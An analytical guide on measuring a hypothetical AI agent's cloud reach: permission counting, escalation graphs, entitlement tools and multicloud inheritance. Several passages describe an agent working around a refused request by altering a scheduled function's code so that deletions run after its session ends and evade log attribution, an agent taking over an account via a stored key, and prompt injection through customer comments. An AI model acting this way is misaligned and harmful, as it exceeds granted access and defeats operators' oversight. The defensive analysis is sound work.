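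A count is also inaccurate unless the formula excludes impossible requests, such as deleting an object from a virtual machine. When the researchers added rules for which actions apply to which resources, the geometric mean of the counts fell by a factor of about 2^390 for policies on EC2, AWS's virtual machine service. The average time rose from 0.65 seconds to about 10 seconds.

Quacky can also count the requests that one policy allows and another doesn't, which could help a reviewer judge the size of a policy change. The tool covers Azure too, and its project page, *Quacky*, also lists Google Cloud.

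### Counting IP addresses at AWS

AWS needed to count IP addresses for S3's Block Public Access setting, which originally treated a policy as public if it gave access to anyone beyond a small set of trusted accounts, networks and users. This approach doesn't suit IP addresses, because one company may own millions of them, while a policy that lists hundreds of large ranges could open a bucket to most of the internet. After talking to customers, AWS decided to call a policy public if it allows access from more than 2^24 (16,777,216) addresses, the size of a /8 range, in which all addresses share their first eight bits.

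D’Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, describe how to check this limit without a general model counter. Their example is a bucket policy with four statements:

- Allow account 444455556666 from 201.0.0.0/7.
- Allow any user named Alice from 14.0.0.0/7.
- Allow any user named Bob from 20.0.0.0/7.
- Deny everyone from 14.0.0.0/8.

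The check first drops the statement about the account, because AWS assigns account numbers and a single account counts as trusted. It keeps the statements about Alice and Bob, since anyone can create a user with either name.

Next, it divides the remaining addresses into ranges that the policy treats uniformly, so it needs to test only one address in each range.

| Range | Number of addresses | Address to test | Does the policy allow any request from it? |
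|---|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | 14.0.0.0 | No |
| 15.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | 15.0.0.0 | Yes, from Alice |
| 20.0.0.0/7 | 33,554,432 | 20.0.0.0 | Yes, from Bob |

The policy allows access from 16,777,216 + 33,554,432 = 50,331,648 addresses, three times the limit, so AWS treats it as public.

One of Zelkova's solvers doesn't support arithmetic, so the researchers also wrote a version without it that works out in advance which combinations of ranges exceed the limit. In this example, access from 20.0.0.0/7 exceeds the limit by itself, as does access from both /8 ranges together. On 700,000 policies containing IP addresses, the version with arithmetic exceeded AWS's three-second time limit 13 times and the version without it 7 times. Both took 8 milliseconds on average.

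D'Antoni and colleagues reject Quacky for this job partly because it took more than 100 seconds on average for EC2 policies. That figure is for Quacky without its main optimization, which cut the average to about 10 seconds, still too slow for AWS. Quacky's model counter also couldn't handle the bit operations that Zelkova uses for addresses.

Counting addresses is useful because their total number is fixed and the limit corresponds to the largest block that a single organization owns. Object names have no fixed total, and a limit on their count has no similar practical meaning.

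### Using counts to check a readable summary

A newer tool, PolicySummarizer, describes the resources a policy allows as a short text pattern. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) gives the example of a musician who shares certain songs and lyrics from a bucket. The exact pattern that the program derives from the policy is more than 4,000 characters long. A language model shortens it to one line, equivalent to "files ending in mp3 in one folder, or in txt in another".

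The program then checks the language model's pattern against the exact one. It divides the number of names that match both patterns by the number that match at least one, which gives 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If the score is below a user-set threshold, the program returns the exact pattern instead. Of 546 AWS policies, 497 scored 1 and 27 scored 0. In a user study, the summaries raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

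This check matters because a language model can explain a policy fluently and still misjudge it. Vatsa and colleagues asked reasoning models to predict whether policies would allow particular requests. The models were right 59% to 68% of the time, while guessing would score about 50%. The best model was Grok 3, from early 2025, so current models would probably do better.

Even so, a summary can have a high score and still be unsafe. Suppose a policy allows every object in sales-data and one salary file in payroll. A summary that left out the salary file would still score almost exactly 1, because it would miss only one name out of an enormous number. For an agent's credential, the operator should have a solver confirm that the summary covers every allowed name.

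The summary also covers only resources, not actions. For ReportAgent, it wouldn't show that the role can overwrite backups but not delete them.

### Why a large count need not mean great harm

The number of allowed strings is a poor measure of harm, mainly because nearly all the strings name things that don't exist. For example, ReportAgent's service control policy protects six of the account's 40 buckets from deletion, those whose names start with "backup-". But if bucket names can use 38 different characters, only one possible name in 38^7, or about 114 billion, starts that way, so the policy barely changes the number of names the credential is allowed to delete.

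Counts also give harmless and harmful actions the same weight. In December 2021, AWS updated a policy for its automated support systems and accidentally included s3:GetObject, which allows reading the contents of stored files. AWS removed the action after a bot published the change and users objected. For a simplified version of the policy, with names of up to 100 characters, Quacky counted 2.22 × 10^205 requests with the action and 1.78 × 10^205 without it.

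Eiers and colleagues describe this as almost an order of magnitude, but their figures differ by a factor of only 1.25. The same policy allowed s3:GetObjectLegalHold, which shows whether a file is locked against deletion. That action applies to the same object names, so removing it should have lowered the count by about as much, though it would have benefited customers far less.

Their results for Azure's built-in storage roles show the same weakness. The role that can write and delete data has a count only about five times that of the read-only role.

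The number of actions a policy allows is also a poor measure of its risk. IAMTrail tracks AWS's ready-made policies, and its page *ReadOnlyAccess* (2026) counts 3,061 actions in the policy of that name. It rates the policy high risk because of four of them, which can read stored parameters and Lambda function settings, where developers often keep credentials. ReportAgent's policy allows only a handful of actions, but they can destroy data in 39 buckets.

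These problems matter more if a program uses the count as a target. Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan's *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (2023) describes a program that reduces a policy's access until the count falls below a chosen limit, while keeping a given set of requests working. Such a program could meet the limit by removing access to millions of unused names while leaving the agent able to delete the production database.

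### Counting against the real inventory

A more useful count covers resources that exist and groups actions by their effect. For a principal *p* and a set of actions *E* that have the same effect, such as destroying data, the count is:

*N*(*p*, *E*) = the number of buckets in which *p* can perform at least one action in *E* on at least one object name, in some circumstances

Eiers and colleagues note that Quacky users can add their real resources to the formula as a constraint. A solver can also check buckets one at a time. Each check still covers every possible object name and source address, but a bucket counts once, however many object names it could contain.

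| Effect | Actions in *E* | Buckets that ReportAgent can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose data | s3:GetObject | 39 |
| Delete objects | s3:DeleteObject | 33 |
| Destroy data by deleting or overwriting | s3:DeleteObject, s3:PutObject | 39 |

The last figure is 39, not 33 + 39 = 72, because the role can also overwrite objects in all 33 buckets where it can delete them. The table requires 40 × 3 = 120 questions. Asked one after another, they would take about 22 seconds at the median speed that Barnett and colleagues measured for AWS's combined analyzer.

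The inventory should come from an administrator's account, because the agent's role may not be able to list everything it can change. It should also include the date, because a new bucket such as database-backup would raise the deletion count to 34. The finding that the role can delete objects in "any bucket" would already cover the new bucket, so an operator should keep the findings as well as the counts.

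One bucket may hold temporary files and another the only copy of the company's accounts, so an operator should record in the inventory what each bucket contains and whether the company could restore it. The function etl-nightly counts as only one item in the inventory, but the agent may gain the function's permissions by changing its code.

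## Tracing permissions gained through other identities

ReportAgent can't delete DynamoDB tables itself, but it can replace the code of the function etl-nightly, which runs under another role that can delete them. ReportAgent's direct reach includes the code update but not the deletions it could lead to.

Security researchers call this kind of gain *privilege escalation*. An agent can escalate without any ill intent, simply by working around a refused request.

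Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026), a collection of deliberately insecure AWS setups for testing security tools, includes an example in which only one role has permission to use a bucket. A second role can assume that role, a third can assume the second, and a user can assume the third. So four identities can reach the bucket, three of them indirectly.

### Five ways to gain permissions

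Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed AWS's documentation for more than 14,000 operations, looking for any that let one identity gain another's permissions. They grouped what they found into 219 templates. Each template names the type of identity that the permissions come from, the type that receives them, and the operations that connect the two. The templates fall into five categories:

| Category | How the holder gains permissions | Example | Templates |
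|---|---|---|---|
| Permission request | Asks AWS to grant an identity more permissions | Attaching a broader policy to itself | 15 |
| Permission delegation | Has another identity or service arrange the grant | Using CloudFormation, which builds resources from templates, to change a function's role | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | Links itself to an identity that already has the permissions | Joining a group | 6 |
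| Code execution | Runs code under another identity | Changing the code of an existing function | 42 |
| Credential takeover | Creates or resets another identity's credentials | Issuing a new access key for another user | 7 |

A reviewer who looks only for permissions to change IAM settings will miss much of this list. ReportAgent has no such permissions, but its permission to update etl-nightly belongs to the fourth category.

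Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) presents a public catalogue that sorts escalation paths differently. One category, empty at launch, is for permissions to read places where people may have left credentials, such as a function's settings. The article leaves open whether these permissions belong with the rest.

For an agent, keys stored in files it can read should count towards its reach, because the PocketOS agent gained control of a Railway account by reading a file. If an object in one of the 39 buckets that ReportAgent can read contains a working key, the role's full reach includes everything the key permits. Policies don't record which objects contain keys, so the operator has to search the buckets' contents as well as the agent's disk.

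### Building the graph

Hu and Khurshid represent an AWS configuration as a graph. Each node is an identity, such as a user, group, role or running service, with a set of permissions. Each edge is a *permission flow*, which points from the identity that has the permissions to the one that can receive them.

An edge is open if permissions already pass along it, as they do from a group to its members. It is closed if someone must first carry out an operation, such as assuming a role. An identity that has permission for that operation can open the edge.

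If *A*(*e*) is the set of permissions that identity *e* has, one round of propagation replaces it with:

*A*′(*e*) = *A*(*e*) ∪ ⋃ { *A*(*d*) : the edge from *d* to *e* is open }

Each identity keeps its own permissions and adds those of every identity with an open edge to it. The program repeats this step until no identity gains new permissions, a state called a *fixed point*. It then checks whether the identity under study has gained a permission that opens a closed edge. If so, the program opens that edge and repeats the process.

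The main example in *TAC* includes a server, the role attached to it, and a second role that can read stored files. The edge from the server's role to the server is open because programs on the server can use that role, while the edge from the storage role to the server is closed.

| Identity | Permissions at the start | At the first fixed point | After the server opens the second edge |
|---|---|---|---|
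| Storage role | Read files, assume the server's role | No change | No change |
| Server's role | Assume the storage role | No change | No change |
| Server | None | Assume the storage role | Assume either role, read files |

The server starts with no permissions of its own and ends with all three in the table, so no further round can add anything.

#### Why the process ends

Permissions in this model are only ever added, and each of the finitely many edges opens at most once. Each round either changes nothing, which ends the propagation, or gives at least one identity a permission it lacked, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of identities multiplied by the number of permissions. The largest configuration that Hu and Khurshid tested had 251 identities and 2,826 permissions, which gives a limit of 709,326. The actual number of rounds is far smaller, because a permission moves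 one edge per round and few chains are long.

The process ends even when permissions form a loop. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues) gives an example with three roles. The first can assume the second, the second can assume the third, and the third can attach policies to the first. The first role can therefore grant itself almost anything, although none of the three policies looks alarming alone. The program finds this after a few rounds and stops because there is nothing left to add.

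The argument requires a fixed set of identities, but some permissions let their holder create new ones. A program can handle this by adding a limited number of placeholder identities in advance and assuming each receives the broadest permissions its creator could grant.

#### From the graph to full reach

For an agent's credential, each node should hold the identity's direct reach under all the policies that apply to it, because a permission that a service control policy blocks is of no use to anyone who gains it. If *T*(*p*) contains the principal *p* and every identity whose permissions it can gain, then:

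*full reach*(*p*) = ⋃ { *direct reach*(*q*) : *q* is in *T*(*p*) }

An operator who has already listed the direct reach of every role needs only *T*(*p*) to calculate the full reach of *p*. If *p* can change policies, the operator also has to recalculate the direct reach of the identities and resources those changes affect.

### ReportAgent's indirect reach

The function etl-nightly runs every night under a role called EtlRole. EtlRole has no permissions boundary, and its identity policy allows it to delete 12 DynamoDB tables. For this example, its other permissions don't matter.

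A permission to update code doesn't always lead to escalation. Datadog Security Labs lists what else must be true, and all of it is true here:

- The function exists.
- It runs under a role.
- The role can do something that the agent can't do directly.
- Something runs the function after the code changes. In this case the nightly schedule does, so ReportAgent doesn't need permission to start it.

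ReportAgent's permission to update the function opens the closed edge from EtlRole to ReportAgent. Propagation then adds the 12 tables to ReportAgent's set. Permission to delete tables opens no further edges, so the process stops.

| Effect | Direct reach | Full reach |
|---|---|---|
| Read objects | 39 buckets | 39 buckets |
| Destroy data by deleting or overwriting objects | 39 buckets | 39 buckets |
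| Delete tables | 0 tables | 12 tables |

The boundary doesn't block these deletions because AWS applies it only to requests that ReportAgent makes. When the function's code sends a request to delete a table, the principal is EtlRole.

| Limit | Does it apply to requests from EtlRole? |
|---|---|
| ReportAgent's identity policy | No |
| ReportAgent's permissions boundary | No |
| A session policy on ReportAgent's session | No |
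| The account's service control policy | Yes |
| The deny statement in payroll's bucket policy | Yes |

Limits on the agent's own role therefore don't protect against indirect access, while limits on the whole account or on the resource usually do. If EtlRole could also delete S3 objects, the service control policy would still protect the backup buckets from deletion.

If the agent changes the code in the afternoon, the new code deletes the tables that night, perhaps hours after the agent's session has expired. Ending the session wouldn't prevent this, because the new code would still be in place. An investigator who searched the logs for deletions by ReportAgent would find none, because EtlRole made the requests.

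### Four ways to search for escalation

#### Pattern lists

In 2018 the security researcher Spencer Gietzen described 21 permissions or combinations of them that allow escalation on AWS. Pacu, a toolkit for testing the security of AWS accounts, checks for these patterns. The scanner Cloudsplaining takes its explanations from the same research, according to its *Privilege Escalation Findings*.

Pattern lists are fast and easy to understand, but they don't follow chains. They can flag a role that can escalate without showing that two users can assume it. They also flag permissions that provide no further access, such as permission to edit a policy that isn't attached to anyone.

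#### Graphs of users and roles

PMapper, short for Principal Mapper, follows chains of access from one identity to another. NCC Group's *Principal Mapper* explains that the tool represents users and roles as a directed graph and simulates AWS's authorization rules on the operator's computer. When someone asks who can perform an action, PMapper also checks whether each identity could do it through another identity. For instance, it finds a user who can't read a file directly but can start a virtual machine that has permission to read it.

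In September 2021, Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* compared these tools:

| Does the tool ... | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow chains of several steps? | Yes | No | No |
| Combine all of an identity's policies? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Check which resources a permission covers? | Yes | No | No |
| Apply service control policies? | Yes | No | No |
| Apply conditions in its escalation report? | No | No | No |

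PMapper is the best match for ReportAgent's case, but the operator would have to query which identities can delete a table. The standard escalation report shows routes to an administrator, and EtlRole isn't an administrator.

Even then, the evidence is mixed on whether PMapper would find the route. Bishop Fox found that it detected escalation through an existing function's code, but a later test, haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026), found that it didn't. According to the later test, PMapper's last release was in January 2022, and it doesn't work with Python 3.10 or newer.

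#### Model checking

An identity can lose permissions as well as gain them during an escalation. For example, attaching a policy that contains both allow and deny statements gives an identity some permissions and takes others away. An attacker might give up one permission to gain a more useful one.

*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) handles such cases by modelling the whole configuration as a state that each action changes. The paper's program writes a logical formula for "the attacker reaches the target in one step" and passes it to a solver. If the solver finds no solution, the program tries two steps, then three, up to a chosen limit. This method is called *bounded model checking*.

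In one of their examples, a department administrator's policy forbids changing the administrator's own role, and a bucket of classified files admits only roles from another department. But the administrator can create new roles and choose their permissions, so a new role could remove the bucket's policy and then read the files. A deny statement on a resource usually protects it, but only while no reachable identity can remove the statement.

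The simpler graph can't represent the loss of a permission. This is mostly harmless when estimating the worst an agent could do, because ignoring losses can only overstate the agent's reach. But the graph must treat the removal of a deny statement as a gain, or it will miss access the agent could obtain.

Shevrin and Margalit tested their program with a security team at a large financial institution, on about 100 AWS accounts that were not yet in production. The team made 141 requests, such as asking who could read the objects in a bucket. Results came back for 99 requests, and the other 42 found nothing within ten steps. About 60% of the routes had only one step, and many of those belonged to people who were supposed to have access. Only two routes had five steps. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing.

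In one case, a deny statement meant to restrict a role had no effect because its policy contained the wrong account number. Someone had apparently copied the policy from another account without changing the number.

The program found routes of up to five steps in a single account in less than 40 seconds. With 80 accounts, finding a two-step route took about six and a half minutes. The model covers only some AWS actions, so a search that finds nothing within ten steps doesn't prove the target is safe. However, the model cautiously treats unfamiliar conditions as met in allow statements and unmet in deny statements.

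*CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) uses planning software, which searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. The goals are harms, such as stealing data or making it unusable, and some require permissions from two identities together. The paper proves that finding the shortest sequence is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. An operator who only wants to know what an agent could reach can compute the fixed point instead, which doesn't require finding the shortest sequence.

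#### Templates and a fixed point

TAC combines a graph with its 219 templates, so it covers more kinds of escalation than PMapper and needs less computation than model checking. It finished most tests within a second, and the largest took less than 40 seconds.

In Bishop Fox's test, PMapper detected several routes through code execution and some through new credentials. NCC Group's own example of the virtual machine also involves running code under another role. Hu and Khurshid therefore go too far when they state that PMapper completely misses delegation, code execution and credential takeover.

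Each edge in a graph also depends on reading the policies correctly. Xu and colleagues describe Security Invariants, an internal AWS tool that uses Zelkova to decide which edges exist. AWS runs it on services before launch, and in 2024 it could analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. Engineers marked 7% of its findings as not useful, usually because another safeguard already dealt with the risk, and 0.1% were incorrect. These figures cover more than 100 kinds of check, including escalation, and don't measure how many problems the tool missed.

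### How many escalations do the tools miss?

In a version of the paper from 2026, Hu and Khurshid compare TAC with the three older tools on three sets of configurations. The figures show how many escalations each tool missed:

| Tool | 500 synthetic configurations | 31 public configurations | 2 real configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0 of 2 |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 2 of 2 |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 2 of 2 |
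| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 2 of 2 |

The results for the older tools on the public set are credible because they correspond to 22, 21 and 19 detections out of 31, the same numbers Bishop Fox reported in 2021. TAC's zeros are harder to interpret.

A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote the configurations for the synthetic tests. Hu and Khurshid told it to base them on AWS's documentation and published research on escalation, and people then checked each one. The configurations are realistic in size, averaging 137 identities. But the templates come from the same kinds of source, so the tests mainly show that TAC recognizes already documented techniques. They are much weaker evidence of how it handles undocumented ones.

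The haitmg.pl comparison shows how much a scanner's score can depend on where the test cases came from. Its author maintains cloud-audit, one of the five scanners, and took 25 of the 57 test cases from that scanner's catalogue, as the article states. Cloud-audit detected all 25 but only 28 of the other 32. Prowler, another open-source scanner, detected 31 of those 32.

Every test contains an escalation, so a program that always reported one would get a perfect score. Hu and Khurshid argue that false alarms are impossible because each tool reports only routes in which every step would work. Bishop Fox's results contradict this for the older tools. Pacu and Cloudsplaining ignored limits on resources, and none of the tools applied conditions in its escalation report, so all of them could report routes that AWS would block.

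The real configurations came from a cloud security startup, and each contains an escalation of at least five steps. Shevrin and Margalit found only two five-step routes in about 100 accounts, so routes this long seem to be rare, and the older tools would probably do better on typical accounts. Two successes are also too few to say much about TAC, because a tool that missed 77% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of catching both.

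**New techniques.** Hu and Khurshid extracted the templates by hand, and someone has to add more as AWS releases new services. By December 2025, Datadog Security Labs had catalogued 65 escalation paths, including 27 that none of the open-source tools it evaluated could detect. Seth Art, who wrote the catalogue, later used AI to help find 17 new paths, according to Conference Intel's *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (2026), a summary of a conference talk. An agent could find a path the same way before anyone adds it to a catalogue.

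TAC still has the broadest documented coverage of the four. If it finds a route, the operator should assume that the agent could take it. Finding no route is good evidence that known techniques would not work, but it does not prove that the credential can reach only what its own permissions allow.

Hu and Khurshid also built a version for auditors who can't see the whole configuration. The customer answers questions about whether particular identities have particular permissions, and can refuse to answer. With up to 100 questions, this version missed 27% of the synthetic escalations, about the same share as Cloudsplaining missed with full access. It found both real escalations within 60 questions. This version could help an operator whose agent can reach accounts that other teams control.

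### Capital One and the limits of a permission graph

In 2019 an intruder stole data on more than 100 million US customers of the bank Capital One. The bank paid an $80 million fine and settled customers' lawsuits for $190 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*.

The intruder searched the internet for servers with misconfigured web application firewalls, which filter traffic to websites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment in *United States v. Paige A. Thompson*, the faulty settings let outside commands reach the servers, which returned credentials for their owners' accounts or roles. KrebsOnSecurity's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) reports that Capital One's firewall had permission to list and read the files in any of the bank's buckets.

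Hu and Khurshid based their example of the server and two roles on this breach, and state that the intruder used the first role to assume a second one with access to the data. The public record suggests a simpler route through a single role. The FBI's complaint, quoted in Cayosoft's *FBI charges former AWS engineer in Capital One breach*, mentions one role, whose name ends in "WAF-Role", and says its credentials gave access to the stored folders. ISACA's *What We Should Learn from the Capital One Data Breach* summarizes the court documents the same way. The Cloud Security Alliance published a reconstruction with two roles, but its author built it in a test environment and warns that parts are speculation.

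If there was only one role, Capital One could have listed what that role could access directly and seen, without an escalation graph, that a firewall could read every bucket. But neither the list nor a graph of permissions would have shown that a stranger could obtain the role's credentials, because the weakness was in the firewall's settings.

An *attack-path graph* includes such weaknesses. Besides identities and permissions, it has nodes for machines, data and the internet. It can have an edge from the internet to a server if the network lets traffic through and a flaw lets the sender control the server. For Capital One, the route would be:

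internet → firewall server → server's role → customer data

Shevrin and Margalit leave the network out of their model and assume that an attacker can log in to any virtual machine. This assumption avoids missing routes through those machines, but it gives an isolated machine the same priority as one open to the internet. With network information, an operator can deal with the exposed machine first.

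Prowler's *Attack Paths* describes an open-source tool that connects resources, permissions and the results of security checks. Several companies sell similar products. Datadog Security Labs' test environments include a function that runs under an administrator's role and can be called by anyone through a public web address. A scanner that examined the address and the role separately could miss the danger of combining them.

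The graph can become outdated when new software flaws are discovered. A server with no known flaw today may have one tomorrow, and the graph will not contain the new edge until a scanner can detect the flaw.

The graph should also include an edge to the agent from anyone who can supply text that it reads. If ReportAgent reads customer comments stored in sales-data, a customer could write a comment that contains instructions. If the agent followed them, the customer could indirectly use everything the agent can reach, including the 12 tables, even if the network blocked every connection from outside.

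## Choosing who does the analysis: provider tools, entitlement products or an agent

A full analysis requires policies, a solver, escalation techniques and network information, and few operators will assemble all of these themselves. They can instead use the cloud provider's tools, buy an entitlement management product, or give a coding agent read-only access and ask it to investigate.

### How an entitlement management tool works

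Entitlement management tools collect permissions from a company's cloud accounts and look for ones it could remove. Vendors call the category CIEM, for cloud infrastructure entitlement management. McPhee (2026), in *GigaOm Radar for Cloud Infrastructure Entitlement Management (CIEM) v3*, compares products from 22 vendors. All of them cover several clouds and recommend smaller sets of permissions. A typical product works in five steps:

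1. It collects identities, policies, resources and activity logs through each provider's interfaces.
2. It converts them to a common format and matches records that describe the same identity in different systems.
3. It works out which identities can reach which resources.
4. It compares the permissions each identity has with those that the logs show it using.
5. It ranks the excess by risk.

Sola Security sells a related product built around a graph of a customer's resources and permissions. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Sola employees, reports that the product stores unchanging snapshots so that a user can reproduce an earlier result. The product adds connections to the graph using fixed rules and matching identifiers. A language model also proposes connections, which the product checks against the data before accepting. The product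 ranks resources by a score that multiplies a measure of each resource's exposure by a measure of its importance to the customer. The language model can adjust the inputs to this score but can't set the score itself.

The comparison in step 4 is a subtraction of sets:

*excess*(*p*) = *granted*(*p*) \ *used*(*p*)

ReportAgent's job uses the permissions to list and read objects, so its excess permissions should be those to write objects, delete objects, delete tables and update the function etl-nightly. Whether a tool finds all four depends on what its logs record.

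### What "unused" proves

AWS includes this comparison in Security Hub, its service for reviewing security problems. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* lists findings for unused roles, access keys, passwords and permissions. The service looks back a fixed 90 days, but customers who want a different period can create their own analyzer in IAM Access Analyzer. Security Hub updates the findings daily at no extra charge, and can draft a smaller policy that keeps only the permissions in use.

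Access Analyzer's unused-access findings, unlike its other findings, come from activity records. They show that AWS recorded no use of a permission during the period, but the job may still need it.

The records also have gaps. AWS tracks individual management actions, such as creating or deleting a resource, but not actions on the data inside. For S3, the untracked actions include GetObject, PutObject and DeleteObject, according to an answer on AWS re:Post. The records for ReportAgent should look like this:

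| Permission | Does the job need it? | What AWS's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Read objects | Yes | The role uses S3, but not which object actions |
| Write objects | No | The same |
| Delete objects | No | The same |
| Delete tables | No | No use |
| Update etl-nightly | No | No use |

The findings could lead the operator to remove the route to the 12 tables, but they wouldn't show that the agent never needs to delete or overwrite objects. Because they cover services and actions rather than individual buckets, they also wouldn't show that the agent reads one folder while its role can read 39 buckets.

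Four other details in AWS's documentation matter for agents:

- AWS doesn't track iam:PassRole, which lets an identity hand a role to a service. Many escalation techniques depend on it.
- The records for a whole service include failed attempts. If an agent tries to delete a table and AWS refuses, DynamoDB appears in the records as a service the role has recently tried to use.
- The records cover only services that an identity's own policies allow. They leave out access that comes solely from a resource's policy.
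- They also ignore permissions boundaries, so they would list DynamoDB among ReportAgent's permitted services even though its boundary blocks it.

An agent can also use a permission it doesn't need. If it strays from its task and reads payroll files that a company forgot to protect, the logs record the access as ordinary use. A tool that builds a policy from those logs would keep the permission.

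#### Rare but necessary permissions

Some jobs need a permission only occasionally, for example to restore a backup or close the annual accounts. A 90-day window misses a task that runs once a year about 75% of the time. AWS keeps service-level records for at least 400 days in most regions, long enough to include an annual task. But those records might show only that the role used S3, not that it restored a backup.

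On its security blog, AWS describes a company that excludes its auditing and incident-response roles from unused-access analysis to avoid misleading findings about roles that people seldom need. Excluding these roles is a poor choice when an agent might use them, because emergency roles are often powerful. The operator should still calculate what such a role can reach.

Policies generated from logs have the same weakness. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) warns that a policy based on a user's recent activity may be too strict and administrators may have to loosen it. NHI Mgmt Group's *Unused cloud permissions are widening enterprise blast radius* suggests removing an inactive identity's access but keeping the identity, so that someone can approve restoring the access if a rare task fails.

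A new credential has no history, so this method can't help an operator check it before the agent's first run. An older credential may have a long history from a different program. Even an agent's own history is a limited guide, because a language model can take different actions the next time it does the same task. The PocketOS token, for example, had presumably never deleted a volume before April 2026.

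### How large is the excess?

Most published figures come from companies that sell tools for reducing permissions. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* has the best-known figure, that identities used only 1% of the permissions they had. The figure is based on more than 500 risk assessments, and the report ends with an offer to try Microsoft's product.

The figure is a poor measure of how dangerous a typical active credential is. More than 60% of the identities had used no permissions in 90 days, so the average mostly reflects abandoned accounts. A single wildcard can also grant hundreds of permissions that nobody considered individually. Microsoft also found that in more than 70% of AWS accounts, at least one virtual machine had access to every S3 bucket. That finding is more informative because it describes what an intruder or a mistaken agent could reach.

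| Vendor | Figure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks (2022) | 99% of identities had excessive permissions | "Excessive" means unused for 60 days |
| Microsoft (2023) | Identities used 1% of their permissions | Many identities were inactive |
| Microsoft (2024) | Identities used 2% of their permissions | Different customers and a longer list of permissions |
| Sonrai Security (reported in 2026) | 92% unused for 90 days | The available summary gives two meanings |

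The first figure comes from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group. The third comes from Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report*. The change from 1% to 2% is not good evidence that customers became more careful. Sonrai's 92% is hard to use because NHI Mgmt Group reports it once as a share of permissions and once as a share of identities with sensitive permissions, which are different quantities.

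Independent evidence comes from *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026), a University of Massachusetts study of 789 open-source applications built on AWS Lambda. The researchers' program reads each application's code rather than logs, finds the requests the code can make, and compares the permissions those requests need with the permissions in the application's policies.

In one application, five functions share a policy that grants six permissions on a database table, but each function needs only one. The function that lists tasks can therefore also delete them. Giving each function just the permission it needs would remove 83% of the permissions.

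Across the whole set, 47.7% of applications had more permissions than their code needed. The median application had nine and needed one. The average application had 683 and needed 2.4, but the 683 mainly reflects wildcards, which 23% of applications used for actions. More worryingly, 21.4% of applications had permissions that could help someone escalate their access, and 18.8% had such permissions without needing them.

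The applications came from public repositories, which may contain more examples and unfinished work than production code does. Reading code can also miss requests that a program constructs only at runtime, which would make necessary permissions look excessive. Yeboah-Duako and Datta partly correct for this by keeping some permissions that fit a function's observed pattern of access.

This method suits an agent whose tools are ordinary programs with fixed requests. It can't determine what an agent with a command shell needs, because the language model writes the requests during the task.

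There is less evidence about AI systems in particular. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* finds that 18% of organizations let AWS's AI services assume roles with seriously excessive permissions. Tenable sells an entitlement product, and the figure is a share of organizations, not of agents.

### Microsoft's change of product

Microsoft's 2023 report advertised Entra Permissions Management, a product Microsoft has since retired. *Important change announcement* (Dadzie, 2025) said that Microsoft would stop selling it to new customers from April 2025. Microsoft retired it on 1 November 2025, a month later than first planned, and directed customers to the vendor Delinea.

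Some functions of Entra Permissions Management remain in Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's broader security product. Microsoft says it calculates effective permissions in Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, compares permissions with actual use, and traces routes from one identity to another. McPhee gave Defender for Cloud the top rating for showing detailed permissions but two stars out of five for reducing them automatically. An operator who finds advice to buy Entra Permissions Management should look at Defender for Cloud or another vendor instead.

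### Why an AWS analysis doesn't work on Azure or Google Cloud

A product that covers all three clouds has to model three different sets of rules. Converting everything to AWS's rules would produce wrong answers, some of them unsafe.

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a grant applies | To the resources the policy names | Throughout the scope of a role assignment | At the level where someone grants the role, and below |
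| Effect of higher levels | Organization policies limit access but never grant it | Roles assigned higher up also apply below | Roles granted higher up also apply below |
| What blocks access | An explicit deny in any applicable policy | Deny assignments, plus locks against changes or deletion | Deny policies |
| Wildcards | In actions and resources | In the actions of a role | Roles contain individual permissions |

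*MLOPS in a multicloud environment* (2024) lists these blocking mechanisms for Azure and Google Cloud. A tool that reads only roles would miss them and overstate what a credential can do.

#### Inheritance on Google Cloud

Google arranges resources in a tree, with an organization at the top, then folders, projects and individual resources. Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu (2023), in *Model Checking Access Control Policies*, turned the documented rules into a formal model. The roles that apply to a resource are the union of those granted on it and those granted at every level above:

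*roles*(*resource*) = *roles granted here* ∪ *roles(parent)*

In one of their examples, a project contains a bucket called upload_here, which has no policy of its own but inherits the project's. Alice has an administrator role for stored objects on the project, so she can delete any file in the bucket. Three other users have a role on the project that lets them only add files. A script that treated a bucket without its own policy as inaccessible would miss all four people.

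ReportAgent's role would work differently on Google Cloud. If the company granted the agent an administrator role for objects across the project, the agent could reach the payroll bucket. The bucket's own grants could give more people access but couldn't take away the agent's. To keep the agent out, the company would have to add a deny policy or grant the role only on selected buckets.

Moving a Google Cloud project to another folder also changes its permissions, because it loses the roles inherited from the old folder and gains those of the new one. Moving an AWS account between organizational units can only change the limits on its principals' permissions.

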